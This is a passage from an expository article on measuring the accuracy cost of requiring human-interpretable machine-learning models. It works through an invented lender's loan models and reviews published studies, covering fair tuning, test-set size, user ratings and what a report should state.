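
Testing many borderline models makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Suppose the lender has ten versions of the additive model, each with a true score of 78%, and a separate group of 40 officers tests each version. Any one version has about a 20% chance of reaching 80%, but the chance that at least one of the ten will is about 89%. The lender would then report a cost based on a model that should have failed. Testing the chosen model again with new officers would usually expose the mistake.

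### Giving both sides a fair chance

Tuning one of the two models more carefully than the other distorts the legibility cost. Most methods have settings that the researcher must choose, such as the number of trees or the smoothness of a curve. Suppose that with careful tuning the boosted trees reach 87.0% and the additive model reaches 86.2%, a cost of 0.8 percentage points. With default settings, they reach only 85.9% and 85.0%. A researcher who tuned only the additive model would report a cost of −0.3 points, and one who tuned only the boosted trees would report 2.0.

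The benchmark by Billa and colleagues set the same limits for every method. Each had at most 50 trials and 6,000 seconds to find good settings for a dataset, then 300 seconds to retrain, with one processor core and the same amount of memory. Equal limits can put slow methods at a disadvantage, and some methods for finding small models are very slow. Billa and colleagues concede that the slowest methods might have done slightly better with more time, but they wanted the limits to be realistic for practical use.

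A researcher can report the legibility cost in accuracy or in computing power. Suppose the additive model would reach 87.0% accuracy if the lender trained it with ten times as much computing power. The cost is then 0.8 points at equal computing power, or ten times the computing power at equal accuracy. Gao and colleagues measured the second kind of cost for their sparse transformers. Both figures are needed, because a model that loses no accuracy might still take much more computing power to train.

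The measured cost also depends on how widely the lender searches for legible models. Finding another model that passes can lower the cost or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. For example, a nine-leaf tree with an accuracy of 83.5% would lower the cost under the ten-part limit from 4.5 to 3.5 percentage points. A measured cost is therefore an upper limit on the lowest achievable cost of legibility, relative to the same unconstrained model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that many researchers don't try to build an interpretable model because they believe it must be less accurate. She adds that training in deep learning and a shortage of good software reinforce the habit. Where she is right, a large reported cost may reflect a lack of effort to find an accurate legible model.

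*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compares a new additive model with existing results on a benchmark of 300 datasets. Even with untuned settings, the model ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. These rankings give a rough idea of how competitive additive models can be, but they don't measure the loss in accuracy, because a method ranked 11th can be far behind the first or almost level with it.

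This model has one curve per input and one surface for every pair of inputs, so a model with ten inputs has 10 + 45 = 55 plots. Under a limit of ten parts, it would count as legible only with four inputs or fewer. Dimitriadis and colleagues judged it interpretable because the plots for four datasets showed trends that made sense to them, but they did not test readers. A version without the surfaces would be easier to read, but it performed worse on the datasets they tried.

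### Measuring accuracy on new cases

The lender should test both models on cases it did not use to train or tune them. Suppose it tries 50 settings for the boosted trees and five for the additive model, and reports the best test result for each. The boosted trees then have ten times as many chances of a lucky result. To avoid this, the lender should choose the settings using one set of applications and measure each model's accuracy once on another.

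The number of test cases limits how small a cost the lender can detect. Suppose that on 1,000 applications, only the boosted trees are right in 29 cases and only the additive model is right in 21. In all the others, both are right or both are wrong. The difference is 8 in 1,000, or 0.8 points, and its approximate 95% interval is

$$\frac{29 - 21}{1000} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{29 + 21}}{1000}$$

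or −0.6 to 2.2 points. The additive model could be the more accurate of the two. With 10,000 applications and the same proportions, the interval is 0.4 to 1.2, and the lender can be fairly sure that the cost is above zero.

The test cases should also resemble those the model will be used on. Dimitriadis and colleagues made 22 datasets harder by holding out a whole region of each from training and using it as the test set. They compared their additive model with LightGBM, a widely used method for boosted trees, and measured how far each model's $R^2$ (the share of variation in the outcome that a model accounts for) fell. The drop was smaller for the additive model on 18 of the datasets. Its average advantage was 0.247, but two datasets account for much of that, and the median was about 0.12.

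The result suggests that a legible model's disadvantage can shrink or disappear when conditions change. It doesn't show the legibility cost in the new region, because a model can lose less accuracy than its rival and still be less accurate. The researchers also chose regions where other prediction methods did especially badly, which is a harsher test than most changes in a lender's customers. A lender that plans to start lending in another country should measure both models on applicants from there, if it can get the data.

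### Ratings from medical students

Rudin considers a smooth trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding unusual when the inputs are meaningful, as income and age are. Researchers have often assumed such a trade-off, in which each gain in accuracy makes a model harder to understand. Diagrams of this idea run from linear regression, the easiest to understand and the least accurate, through decision trees, support vector machines and collections of trees, to deep neural networks at the other end. Rudin calls one such diagram, from the US defence research agency DARPA, fictional.

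In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (2022), Herm, Heinrich and colleagues checked the diagram against people's opinions. They trained all five types of model to detect heart disease from 13 facts about each of 303 patients, and brain tumours from 3,762 scans. About 100 medical students per task then saw how each model reached particular predictions and rated the explanation from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). The students had no time limit and did not know how accurate the models were.

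| Model | Heart: accuracy | Heart: median rating | Brain: accuracy | Brain: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

The ratings fall into three groups and do not follow a steady curve. The two tree-based models were rated highest, followed by linear regression and the support vector machine, and then the neural network. On both tasks, the decision tree was more accurate than linear regression and was also rated higher, which a steady trade-off would rule out. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) had found a similar departure from the assumed curve on four other datasets, and concluded that the trade-off depends on the situation.

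If the threshold is a median rating of 4, then on both datasets the random forest is the most accurate model that passes. The legibility cost is 6.9 points on the heart data and 23.4 on the brain scans. The 6.9-point cost could easily be due to chance, since only linear regression's accuracy differed significantly from the others on the heart data.

The second figure is less reliable than it looks because the search for legible models was narrow. Linear regression was less accurate on the scans than always answering "no tumour", which would have been right 55% of the time. None of the five models was an image model designed to be legible. The concept bottlenecks that Koh and colleagues trained on knee X-rays lost no accuracy, and a similar model might have narrowed the gap here.

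The forest's rating is also questionable, because the forest had 100 trees and the students did not see all of them. If the whole forest fails, the decision tree becomes the best model that passes, and the cost rises to 10.6 points on the heart data and 31.5 on the scans.

In a second survey, 98 students rated explanations added to the neural network for brain scans. The median rating was 2 without an explanation and 6 with one that marked the relevant part of the scan or showed similar scans. A lender or hospital that accepted ratings of added explanations would count the network as human-understandable and report a cost of zero.

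Herm and colleagues measured only what people thought of the explanations. They assumed that these opinions correlate with understanding but did not check this. Hase and Bansal found no evidence of such a correlation, so these costs may be a poor guide to what the students could do with the models.

### Studies of ability and of the models' properties

Bell and colleagues tested participants' ability with one task on a model's output and one on its most important input, and also asked for ratings. They hoped to find a rule for how much accuracy would be lost for a given gain in explainability, but found none. Neither task showed a significant overall difference between black boxes and conventionally interpretable models. Participants even rated the black boxes more favourably because they found the interpretable models more confusing.

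One reason may be that people given an interpretable model had more to read. They saw a tree diagram or a formula, while half of the black-box versions came with only a general summary. In the education study, participants who said they were confused were also much worse at predicting the model's outputs, except with the black box that had only the summary. This would fit information overload, but people who found the task difficult for other reasons might also have called the model confusing.

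The experiment can't give a complete legibility cost, because participants did not work with the best models. For predicting which students would fail, the best models were XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, and logistic regression. Participants saw a random forest, a linear regression and a decision tree instead.

| Model for student results | Accuracy | Precision in the top-ranked quarter | Tested with people |
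|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.77 | No |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | No |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Linear regression | 0.87 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | Yes |

If logistic regression counts as legible because of its type, requiring legibility lowers accuracy by 0.01 and does not lower precision. If a model counts only after a test shows that people understand it, and linear regression passes, the requirement lowers accuracy by 0.02 and precision by 0.07. People would probably understand the two kinds of regression about equally well, but nobody has tested this.

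Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested performance much more extensively. They compared seven types of additive model with seven common alternatives (five black boxes, decision trees, and ordinary linear or logistic regression) on 20 datasets. They tuned the models extensively, using 68,500 training runs, an average of about 245 per method per dataset. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

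They judged legibility by inspecting the models' plots instead of collecting ratings or testing what readers could do. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, they looked for six properties, including sparsity, smoothness and monotonicity. Their study is good evidence that additive models can compete with black boxes, but it can't establish that a loan officer would understand the curves. Even among the experienced people Kaur and colleagues surveyed, few could explain what such charts measured.

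A larger set of comparisons supports the performance result. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither kind of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and with more inputs, although their advantage narrowed over the years. The review's findings depend on how fairly the original researchers treated both methods, but the effect of dataset size fits Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis of overfitting.

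Together, these studies are good evidence against a steady trade-off between accuracy and legibility. They disagree on the size of the legibility cost, and their figures can't be pooled, because each measures something different. The invented loan models have the same problem on a smaller scale. The more accurate models are less legible when legibility is measured by number of parts, but the order reverses when it is measured by error detection. The most accurate of the four models that people can use is then also the most legible.

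### What to report

Someone who reads a legibility cost needs enough information to repeat the calculation and to judge whether it applies to their own readers. A full report would state the following, here filled in for the invented loan models:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Performance measure and test cases | Accuracy on 10,000 new applications from the lender's usual customers |
| Unconstrained model | Boosted trees, 87.0% |
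| Search for legible models | Additive models, concept models, trees of up to eight leaves and lists of up to five rules |
| Tuning and computing | 50 trials and equal computing time for each type of model |
| What readers saw | The whole model, with trees as diagrams and curves as charts |
| Task and choice of cases | Predict the output for 40 applications, half of which the model got wrong |
| Readers | 40 loan officers with no training in machine learning |
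| Time and aids | 20 minutes to study the model, then no limit; no calculator |
| Baseline | Officers' score on the same kind of cases without seeing the model |
| Threshold, and when the lender set it | Average score of 80%, set before the test |
| Scores with intervals | Additive model 84% (79 to 89), and likewise for the others |
| Cost and range | 0.8 points, with a range of 0.8 to 4.5 |
| Cost under other plausible tests | 4.5 points with 30 seconds per application; 3.0 points with lay readers |

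The report should note if the model's output is an explanation or a worked solution. If the task is to find errors, it should give hits and false alarms separately. It should also include the models that failed to meet the threshold, with their accuracies and scores, so that a lender with a different threshold can recalculate the cost without recruiting new participants.
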